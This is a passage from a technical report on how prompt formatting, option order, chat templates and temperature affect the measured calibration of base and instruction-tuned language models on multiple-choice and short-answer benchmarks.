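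| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.115 |

For Gemma 3 4B, a separate space raised the base model's ECE a lot but hardly changed the tuned model's. This made the gap between the two models 0.057 smaller, a change nearly as large as GPT-4's gap of 0.067. A researcher who used a separate space would have attributed too little of the tuned model's error to tuning.

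Among the other pairs, Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. But Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew mainly because the tuned model got worse, and both Mistral models improved by about the same amount.

The pattern looks even less general on the five other datasets. Joining the space widened Gemma's gap on all five, but it lowered the gap in 11 of the 15 comparisons for the other three pairs. Llama 3.1 70B's gap changed sign on every dataset. Those gaps were all 0.02 or smaller, and OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so some of the reversals may be noise.

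The tuned models also had a different prompt, with chat markers and an instruction to reply in the form "Answer: X", so it is unclear whether tuning itself made Gemma less sensitive to the space.

The joined version is the better default for both models because it matches how the tokenizer treats normal text. A reply opening such as "The correct option is:" should likewise end at the colon, without a trailing space. The software should then look up the probability of " B" and can add that of "B", since either token gives the same answer.

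### Solved examples, label symbols and the place of the options

*Mind the Gap* also tested other changes to the prompt, again with the Llama 3.1 8B base model on MMLU.

| Prompt | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joined | ECE, separate | ECE, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Labels in parentheses | 62.1% | 64.2% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
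| Space before each letter in the list | 61.9% | 63.3% | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Options before the question | 44.5% | 48.0% | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| Shuffled options (average of five orders) | 61.5% | 63.4% | 0.030 | 0.006 |

Numbers give the same result in both columns because Llama's tokenizer splits " 2" into a space and "2", so no single token contains both. Numbers look better calibrated than letters when the space before the letter is a separate token, and worse when the space and letter share a token. A difference between letters and numbers can therefore come from how the space is tokenized rather than from the type of label.

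The main argument for a separate space is that the answer token should match the one in the list. The row with a space before each letter helps test this, because those spaces make the joined label match the list. ECE was slightly higher than with the original list, so matching the list seems to matter little.

Putting the options before the question worsened results the most. The model processes text from left to right, so it can't use the question when it processes the options.

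Solved examples tend to improve the calibration of base models, as Kadavath and colleagues found. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE with a joined space fell from 0.0050 to 0.0037 when the prompt included five examples. In He and colleagues' plain prompts, examples helped base models much more than tuned ones, so adding them can widen the calibration gap between the two.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompt styles on 12 tuned models and found a more favorable result. Prompts with solved examples gave the best calibration 546 times, compared with 227 for the next style. But most of the methods counted train a separate model to predict whether an answer is right, so the result is limited evidence about token probabilities themselves.

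### "None of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration fell when they replaced option D with "none of the above", which was the right answer whenever option D had been correct. In the Australia question, it would be right if it replaced Canberra but not if it replaced Perth, because Canberra would still be an option.

The usual format only requires a model to compare concrete answers. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge that all the other answers are wrong. Even 20 solved examples did not improve the results with this option. But when Kadavath and colleagues asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The problem therefore seems to be more the unusual option than judging answers one at a time. These results are from 2022, and newer models may handle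 the option better.

### Option order and preferred positions

The order of the options should not matter, but many models favor a particular letter or position. Suppose a model would give Sydney 0.30, Canberra 0.55, Melbourne 0.10 and Perth 0.05 if it had no such preference. Now suppose it triples the weight of whatever option has the letter A. Rotating the options through the four positions gives these confidences after renormalization:

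| Option at A | Sydney | Canberra | Confidence in the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.56 (wrong) |
| Canberra | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Melbourne | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Perth | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The model's confidence in Canberra ranges from 0.34 to 0.79, and in one order it chooses Sydney.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured this effect in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They asked every question once per rotation. A question whose answer stays on the same option lands on each letter exactly once, so only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven. This gives an exact identity:

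$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = F \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

Here $f$ is each letter's share of all the answers, $F$ is the share of questions whose answer changes (the flip rate), and $g$ is each letter's share of the answers to those questions. SD is the standard deviation across letters. For example, if 40 percent of questions flip and the model answers A 40 percent of the time on those and 25 percent of the time on the rest, it chooses A on 31 percent of all answers. The overall share therefore understates the model's preference for A on the questions where order matters.

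Accurate models had a much lower flip rate. Within a model, flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. When every correct answer was moved to a single letter, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter averaged 16.7 percentage points on benchmarks with at least three options.

ECE can stay stable across option orders even when the confidence in each answer changes, because individual errors can cancel over a large test whose correct answers are spread evenly among the options. With a joined space, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE stayed between 0.004 and 0.006 across the original order and five random ones.

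The answer options that models favor differ from model to model. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often favored the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the third. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D.

Researchers also disagree about whether the letter or the position causes the preference, and *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute. Rotating the options can't settle this, because the first position always has the letter A. Printing the letters out of order would separate the two, but would also make the prompt more unusual.

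### Reworded questions and instructions

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, studied paraphrased questions with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They sampled 12 answers to each question, either all from one wording or divided among up to six paraphrases, and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty score. They use "calibration" to mean the AUROC of that score, so the table shows, in percent, how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

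| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 87.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 79.2 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing clearly helped the chat model but had little effect on the base model, removing roughly half of the difference between them. This suggests that part of the chat model's apparent damage was sensitivity to a particular wording.

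Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the spread came from differences between paraphrases. The chat model had the higher share in all eight comparisons. With two paraphrases on Natural Questions, the share was 32.1 percent for the chat model and 25.5 percent for the base model. With six paraphrases, the difference shrank to about one percentage point. This is decent evidence about one pair of 2023 models, but it does not measure the ECE of token probabilities.

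Newer tests suggest that rephrasing an instruction matters much less than changing what it asks for. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 tuned models ten similar instructions that all asked for a short answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answers had the same meaning, the standard deviation of the answer's token-probability confidence across wordings averaged about 0.06 on SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

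*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) changed the instructions more. It tested five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of questions. Each model first answered a prompt that asked for a short guess and a stated probability. Kim and Kang then kept that answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities after different prompts.

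Mean confidence was 0.149 when the prompt contained only the question and "Answer:", and 0.732 with the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average ECE was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308), but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations with the short prompt and overconfident in all 20 with the full one. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 with the full prompt, so the prompt also changed how well confidence ranked the answers.

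Most of the difference came from telling the model to give only a short guess. In a matched comparison, that instruction alone raised mean confidence from 0.19 to 0.56. Without it, much of a tuned model's probability goes to full sentences. The full prompt also has an advantage because the model chose the answer under that prompt.

The problem mostly did not occur with multiple-choice questions. When both prompts listed the options and asked for a letter, ECE changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, so researchers can't assume that a newer model will be unaffected.

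On the free-text questions, changing the prompt altered ECE by an average of 0.287 for the tuned models and 0.140 for their base versions. This agrees with the Llama 2 result, but many base models ignored the requested format. Kim and Kang could use only 12 percent of the Ministral base model's answers and 16 percent of the Llama base model's, and the usable answers may be unusual. A better comparison would measure the ECE of both versions on the same reworded multiple-choice questions.

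### Averaging over orders and wordings

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities for each option. Four rotations put every option in every position once, so a simple letter preference largely cancels. In the example above, the average confidence in Canberra is 0.52, close to the 0.55 it would have without the preference.

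Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested this on two small tuned models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Over eight orders, the smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77 percent of questions, and the larger one on 55 percent. Averaging four orders greatly reduced ECE:

| Model | Confidence, one order | Accuracy, one order | ECE, one order | Confidence, four orders | Accuracy, four orders | ECE, four orders |
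|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 |

Most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The smaller model's confidence fell by 0.097 and its accuracy rose by 0.053, which together account for its whole drop in ECE. Lower confidence accounts for three quarters of the larger model's drop in ECE.

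Averaging lowers confidence by construction. If $p_k(i)$ is the probability of option $i$ in order $k$, then

$$\max_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_i p_k(i)$$

The left side is the confidence after averaging, and the right side is the average confidence of the separate runs. They are equal only if the same option has the highest probability, or ties for it, in every order. In the Australia example, they are 0.52 and 0.58.

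Averaging over option orders helps an overconfident model but can harm a calibrated one. If a base model's confidence matches its accuracy in a single order, averaging will usually lower its confidence while accuracy stays the same or rises, making it underconfident. Khan and colleagues found that averaging turned a version of Qwen3-0.6B compressed to 4-bit weights from overconfident to underconfident, as its confidence fell from 0.683 to 0.391 and its accuracy rose from 0.351 to 0.477. Averaging can therefore shrink the calibration gap between a base model and a tuned one by improving the tuned model's calibration and worsening the base model's, even though neither model has changed.

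Some methods multiply the probabilities from different option orders instead of averaging them, which is fine for choosing an answer but can inflate confidence. If two orders both give one option 0.8 and another 0.2, multiplying and renormalizing gives 0.94, while averaging gives 0.8. When Ok and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from each order by those from its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Agreement between orders is therefore evidence that an answer is stable, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

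An alternative that takes less computation estimates the model's preference for each letter on a small sample of questions, then divides the label probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate. In Ok and colleagues' tests, a sample of 5 percent of the questions reduced the effect of moving the correct answer about as much as the product did. The flip rate hardly changed, though, and they did not measure calibration. This correction also needs the label probabilities. *GYROval* describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

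*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) similarly reports that averaging over more rewordings of an instruction, up to 20, generally reduced calibration error. Those models control robots, so the result is only indirect evidence about chat models.

Testing four option orders with five prompt wordings takes 20 runs per question, or about 281,000 runs for the 14,042 questions in MMLU. Measuring the calibration gap between two models doubles that total. For multiple-choice tests, four rotations of the options with one wording are a reasonable compromise. Researchers should report ECE and mean confidence for each order as well as for the average, so that readers can see how much of any reduction in the gap comes from averaging.

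## Measuring with and without the chat template

An evaluator controls the spaces, solved examples and option order in a prompt. With a tuned model, software normally wraps that prompt in a chat template, which can also change measured confidence. A base model doesn't normally have a chat template.

### What a template adds

Base and tuned models both just continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains. Developers therefore choose a layout that turns a conversation into one sequence, use it throughout post-training, and publish it with the model. For the Australia question, a typical template produces this input, in order:

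| Piece | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Start token | One special token at the beginning of the input |
| System message | A special token that opens a turn, the word "system", the message itself, and an end-of-turn token |
| User header | The turn-opening token, the word "user" and a line break |
| User's text | The question and the four options, in ordinary tokens |
| End-of-turn token | One special token that closes the user's turn |
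| Assistant header | The turn-opening token, the word "assistant" and a line break |
| Reply | The position where the evaluator reads B, sometimes after an opening such as "Answer:" |

Each special token is a single vocabulary entry that ordinary text doesn't contain. Template layouts vary a lot between models. For example, Mixtral's template, shown in Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats*, puts tags around the user's text and has no separate assistant header.

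A chat template may add a system message even when the evaluator writes none. In Kim and Kang's tests, Qwen2.5's template added a short message telling the model that Alibaba Cloud created it, and Ministral 3's added a long default message. The Llama 3 and Mistral 7B templates added no message. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5's template started the reply with an empty reasoning block.

### How templates go wrong

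A model returns probabilities for any sequence, so a badly built input doesn't cause an error. Checking label mass reveals only some of these mistakes.

| Mistake | What the model receives | Likely effect on label mass |
|---|---|---|
| No template | A plain document | Often small if the text ends with "Answer:" |
| Two start tokens | An unusual beginning, then the normal input | Often small |
| No assistant header | Input that stops after the user's turn | Falls to near zero, because a header should come next |
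| Assistant turn closed too early | "Answer:" and then an end-of-turn token | Falls to near zero, because a new turn should come next |
| Assistant header added after the opening | "Answer:" and then the start of another reply | Falls if the model prefers to start with a sentence |

The doubled start token usually comes from applying the template and tokenizing the result in separate steps, because the template already adds a start token and many tokenizers add another by default. Leaving out the assistant header can make the model continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templating*.

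Evaluators can easily close the assistant's turn too early when they supply the start of its reply. If the software treats "Answer:" as a finished message, it adds an end-of-turn token after the colon. The labels A to D might then have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00001 and 0.00001. Renormalizing gives B a confidence of 0.40, which looks like a normal result from an unsure model. Hugging Face's software has a setting that continues the last message instead of closing it. According to the LM Evaluation Harness's *LM base class* page, developers should turn off the automatic assistant header when they supply the start of the reply themselves.

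Another mistake is to leave reasoning on in a reasoning model's template. The reply then normally starts with reasoning, so the labels have almost no probability at the first token. The simplest way to catch all these mistakes is to print the complete token list for one question, up to the position where the label is read.

### Comparing with a model that has no template

When comparing a base model with its tuned version, using the chat template only for the tuned model tests that model as people use it, but gives the two models different inputs. Leaving the template out for both keeps the input the same, but tests the tuned model under conditions that differ from its training.

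Giving the base model a template doesn't solve this. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies another model's template and updates the model to match. But the base model hasn't been trained on any new special tokens, and training it to use them would make it no longer a base model.

*LLM DNA* (2025) argues that leaving the template out is the fairer way to compare tuned models with base models. It represents each model by a compact summary of its responses and uses these summaries to predict which models are related. Removing the template from tuned models raised prediction accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Omitting the template makes sense for tracing a model's origins, but for calibration, greater similarity to the base model could mean that the test misses behavior users would see.

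### A comparison with three arms

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE with and without the chat template. They tested six pairs of open base and tuned models on MMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt, under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The first two conditions differ only in the model, so the change in ECE between them measures the effect of tuning. The change from the second to the third is meant to measure the effect of the template.

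| Model pair | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, no template | Tuned ECE, template | Added by tuning | Added by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.197 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.322 | 0.038 |
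| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.027 |

On average, tuning added 13.1 points to ECE and the template added another 2.74, about 17 percent of the total increase. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template raised it by another 1.1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template makes it worse.

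The models varied widely around this average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two steps added almost the same amount, and for Llama 3.1 70B, the template added more than tuning did. For Qwen3 4B, the template accounted for about 1 percent of the rise. Gemma 3 4B alone contributed 41 percent of the total rise from tuning, so a different choice of models could easily have given a different share for the template.

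The template's effect on confidence seems to have varied less across models than its effect on ECE. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an estimate of an overconfident model's average confidence. By that estimate, the template raised confidence by between 0.02 and 0.05 in all six models. Qwen3 4B's confidence rose from 0.938 to 0.971, and its accuracy rose almost as much, from 0.698 to 0.730, so its ECE barely changed. The estimate is rough, since it puts Gemma 3 4B's confidence with the template slightly above 1, the maximum possible value.

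### Checking the design

The paper describes binning all four options, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but its results don't fit that description. Averaged over four options, the Brier score is at most 0.25 for a question answered correctly and 0.5 for one answered incorrectly. Gemma 3 4B answers 58.1 percent of questions correctly with the template, so its score can't exceed 0.36, but the paper reports 0.416. The results fit a calculation that uses only the chosen answer.

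Binning only the chosen answers instead of every option affects comparisons with GPT-4. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and is right 58 percent of the time. Binning the chosen answers gives an ECE of 0.42. Binning every option gives 0.21, because each of the three rejected options has a confidence near 0 and is right 14 percent of the time. For very confident models, the ECEs in the table are therefore about twice what OpenAI's method would give, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's gap of 0.067.

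The paper and its appendix don't give the number of questions used. But 15 of the 18 printed accuracies are multiples of 1/285, and only about 3 percent of two-decimal percentages would match by chance. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the test probably used five questions from each, or 285 in total. The three accuracies that don't match are all for tuned Gemma models.

With so few questions, some calibration error appears by chance. If 285 answers from a perfectly calibrated model were spread evenly over the eight bins from 0.2 to 1, the expected ECE would be about 0.06. The base models averaged 0.062, so they may have been almost perfectly calibrated. Tuning may therefore have added slightly more than 13.1 points of calibration error.

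A single template step of 0.02 or 0.03 is weak evidence because it could be noise. If the template changed whether 30 of the 285 answers were right, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 0.019. All six steps go in the same direction, which is better evidence, but the models probably answered mostly the same questions, so the steps may not be independent.

The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the template prompt tells the model to answer the question. The word "Answer:" also moves from the end of the prompt to the start of the assistant's turn. The second step therefore measures the combined effect of the template, the rewording and the move. The paper doesn't report label mass or say whether the probabilities were renormalized, so a change in label mass could also have contributed.

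In Kim and Kang's free-text tests, moving "Answer:" into the assistant's turn changed ECE by an average of 0.031 in absolute terms, compared with 0.175 for the instruction to give only a short guess. The rewording in the MMLU prompts is milder, and multiple-choice questions are mostly less sensitive to wording, but wording alone could still plausibly produce a change of 0.027.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, provides a partial check. It tested five of the same tuned models on MMLU with the template but without the instruction sentence.

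| Tuned model, with template | ECE with instruction | ECE without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.245 | 0.242 |

The averages are almost identical, so the added sentence probably doesn't explain the average template step. It could explain a good part of the step for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE is 0.022 lower without the sentence. A cleaner experiment would use the same words in every arm, add only the special tokens and headers in the third, and run all of MMLU.

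### Other evidence on the template's effect

The template doesn't always raise measured confidence. For example, He and colleagues found that tuned models were underconfident with a conversation layout and bare letters, and a lower label mass could have caused this. In the three-arm study, "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn made a letter the natural next token. The difference suggests that a template can lower raw confidence by changing how replies start, but raise confidence in the chosen option once the format is fixed.

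In that layout, the larger tuned models sometimes kept their preferred reply format even when the prompt included solved examples. The tuned models were miscalibrated both with and without the chat template, so the template is unlikely to be the main cause.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models whether a proposed answer was correct and read the probability of "true". Average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the tuned models without the template and 0.288 with it. Tuning again had a much larger effect than the template. The template lowered ECE for three of the six tuned models, so its effect depends on the question as well as the model.

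The tuned models were also more confident in an answer placed in the assistant's turn than in the same answer placed in the user's turn. The probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher on average, and 7.6 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the open models' average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, below the result without a template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference in confidence an ownership bias. They also changed "your answer" to "the answer" in some prompts, so wording may explain part of the effect.

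Research on longer replies also suggests that templates concentrate probability. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that a model's output was less varied and had lower entropy with a full template than with a simpler prompt, even at higher temperatures. Chat-style prompts improved the quality of replies, but a plain written instruction worked better than the full template. These tests covered whole replies, so they are only indirect evidence about label probabilities.

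A template can also lower accuracy if the scoring method doesn't suit it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated an earlier study's math tests with a limit of 50 tokens per reply. With the template, three Qwen models scored below the earlier published results in every comparison, and the researchers left it out. The scores were probably lower because the template encouraged longer replies that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Reading a label's probability avoids this problem.

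### The date inside the template

Some templates, including those of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, insert the current date above the evaluator's system message, so the prompt changes from day to day. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine tuned models with every date in 2024 and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. On MMLU, the difference in ECE between the best and worst dates averaged 2.55 points. That is close to the 2.74 points attributed to the template, but it compares the two most extreme days of the year. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation across dates was only about 0.4 points.

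The MMLU effect may also be smaller on the full test. The paper lists the full MMLU, but 16 of its 18 reported differences in MMLU accuracy are multiples of 1/285, so these results probably come from a small sample as well. No date was consistently better than another. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model had lower confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date and keeping the rest of the template, or using a fixed date and reporting it. Neither may be possible with a hosted model. They called Qwen3, whose default template has no date, through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system message. The model still output the current date, so the provider had added it.

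### What evaluation tools do by default

The lm-evaluation-harness applies no chat template unless the user asks for one, according to its *Entry points* page. An evaluator who runs a tuned model with the default settings is therefore testing it without a template, as in the second arm of the three-arm study, perhaps without realizing it.

Turning the template on changes the prompt's layout as well as its special tokens. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* guide shows "Answer:" at the end of the user's turn and the label as the first token of the reply, with no space before it. The three-arm study put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn instead, so two evaluators can both report using the template and still read the label in different contexts. The harness has a setting for adding fixed text to the start of the reply. By default, it also splits solved examples into separate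 user and assistant turns, so the few-shot prompt differs from the base model's.

The harness can't score labels through interfaces that accept only chat messages. It needs a completion interface, which accepts a single string of text. The evaluator can apply the chat template to that text before sending it.

By contrast, NVIDIA's evaluation service defaults to chat for tasks that support both chat and plain completion, according to its *LM Harness Evaluation Type* page. Its task list, in *LM Evaluation Harness*, also includes a separate version of ARC-Challenge that applies a template and uses no solved examples by default. The same model can therefore get different scores from two services that use the harness.

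Public evaluations haven't always used the same chat template setting for every model either. In a request titled *Updated "use_chat_template" to false*, a user asked for a model to "be evaluated without chat template", and a maintainer accepted the change. When two models are evaluated with different settings, readers can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the template.

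*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports its setup more carefully. It prints the exact user message for each task, specifies that both model families received it through their official templates with an assistant header, and fixes the tokenizer version so the template's default text can't change between runs. A study of the calibration gap should give the same details for the tuned model with and without its template, as well as the plain prompt for the base model.

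## Temperature in sampling, in reported probabilities and as a correction

A chat template changes the model's input. Temperature leaves the input and the logits alone and changes only the step from logits to probabilities. Researchers meet it in the probabilities that software reports, in the replies they sample, and in the correction they apply to an overconfident model. The same formula covers all of these uses:

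$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability at $T = 1$. With the second form, anyone who has the probabilities can change the temperature without the logits.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally, so the top option is 57 times as likely as each of the others. At a temperature of 2.5, that ratio falls to 57^0.4, or about 5.04, and the top option's confidence falls to 5.04/(5.04 + 3), or about 0.63. The table also includes Canberra's renormalized confidence from the original Australia example.

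| Temperature | Top option at 0.95 | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Very high | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Temperature never changes which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. It can change the order of confidences across questions, so AUROC can change slightly. For example, an answer at 0.58 with three alternatives at 0.14 each initially ranks above an answer at 0.55 with one alternative at 0.45. At a temperature of 2.5, the first drops to 0.37 and the second only to 0.52.

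### Whether reported probabilities include the temperature

A developer who asks for a reply at a temperature of 0.7 may get log-probabilities from before or after the division by 0.7. The difference can be larger than GPT-4's calibration gap of 0.067. If a model is right in 86 percent of cases like the Canberra one, a confidence of 0.86 is perfectly calibrated, but the 0.94 reported after the division is too high by 0.08. In a study that ran the tuned model at 0.7 and the base model at 1, this difference would look like an effect of tuning.

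vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, now returns the values from before temperature by default. A setting called the log-probability mode has four options: raw or processed log-probabilities, and raw or processed logits. Raw values come before any adjustment. Processed values come after all of them, including temperature and truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches $p$.

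vLLM described the new default as a change in meaning from its previous engine, V0, which it has since retired. Two studies with the same model, prompt and temperature could therefore report different probabilities because they used different versions of vLLM. The two definitions give the same probabilities at a temperature of 1 without truncation or penalties.

The best evidence for OpenAI's models is an example in the company's archived notebook on log-probabilities. The request function sets the temperature to 0, yet one printed result gives two candidate tokens 56 and 44 percent. Applying a temperature of 0 would have given the first token 100 percent, so the service seems to have reported probabilities calculated before applying temperature. This is an inference about GPT-4o mini, and it may not hold at other temperatures because software often handles 0 as a special case to avoid dividing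 by zero.

In Google's guide for Gemini, Dong defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. The guide doesn't specify whether that probability is calculated before or after temperature is applied.

### A test with two requests

Two requests are enough to find out:

1. Choose a prompt for which the two most likely first tokens both have a fair amount of probability. Ask for a single token and a list of alternatives.
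2. Send the prompt at a temperature of 1 and again at 0.5, with truncation off and everything else unchanged.
3. In each result, subtract the second token's log-probability from the first token's.

The total in the softmax cancels in this subtraction, which leaves

$$\log p_i(T) - \log p_j(T) = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

The difference is the same in both results if the service reports values from before temperature is applied, and it doubles if the values are from after. For Canberra and Sydney, whose logits are 5 and 3, it would go from 2 to 4. A third request with top-p at 0.5 checks for truncation. Canberra's label has a probability of 0.69 over the whole vocabulary, so it would be the only token left and would be returned with a probability of 1.

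Each request needs a few repeats, because a developer on OpenAI's forum reported in *Logprobs inconsistent between runs for 4o* that the company's models return different log-probabilities for the same input between runs. A doubling of the difference should still be noticeable if the starting difference is large enough.

Sampling the token about 50 times at a temperature of 1 and comparing the counts with the reported probabilities is also a useful check. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a developer described a case in which the model almost always answered "8", although "7" had the higher reported probability and the reported values were 0.00000001 or less. The cause is unclear, but reported probabilities like these are useless as confidences.

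If the values do include the temperature, researchers can recover the confidence at a temperature of 1 by raising each label's reported probability to the power $T$ and renormalizing over the labels. For Canberra at a temperature of 0.5, this turns 0.98 back into 0.86. This fails if truncation has removed a label, and no method can recover the original values if the temperature was 0.

### Counting sampled answers

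Researchers can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. This works with models that return no log-probabilities. According to the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, these include two recent Gemini models.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used this method for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They sampled ten answers per question, used a GPT model to identify equivalent answers, and took the most common answer's share of the ten as the confidence.

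Such a share estimates the probability at the temperature used for sampling. For a single-token answer, lowering the temperature inflates the share exactly as in the first table. Canberra would get about 86 of 100 samples at a temperature of 1, 98 at 0.5 and all 100 at 0. Sampling at 0 will therefore show complete confidence on every question, apart from any randomness in the service.

In longer replies, temperature acts on every token, and its effect on the answer is harder to predict. Suppose a model can begin its reply in four ways. Three lead to Canberra, with a probability of 0.2 each, and one leads to Sydney, with a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the model answers Canberra with a probability of 0.60. At 0.5, this falls to 0.43, because a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely opening, which leads to Sydney. At 0, the model always answers Sydney.

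Truncation also inflates the sample shares of likely answers. Tian and colleagues kept each closed model's default settings, with top-p at 0.7 for Claude and 1.0 for the GPT models. At 0.7, a single-token answer with a probability of 0.75 appears in every sample. They rank the calibration of the Claude models' probabilities roughly between that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the different settings make this ranking unreliable.

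Ten samples also give a rough estimate. The standard error of a share $s$ from $n$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At a true share of 0.5, this is 0.16 for ten samples, and bringing it down to 0.05 takes 100.

Using the most common answer's share of the samples as the confidence biases the estimate upward. If two answers are equally likely, each has a true share of 0.5, but the one that comes up more often in 10 samples has an average share of 0.62, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 0.12 on such questions. The average share falls to 0.59 with 20 samples and 0.54 with 100. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and found no meaningful improvement in calibration, but this is a weak check because going from 10 samples to 20 would remove only about 0.035 of the bias, even in the worst two-answer case.

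They also fitted a temperature to the shares, with these results:

| Model | TriviaQA, ECE before | After | SciQ, ECE before | After | TruthfulQA, ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.451 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.445 | 0.334 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.409 | 0.368 |
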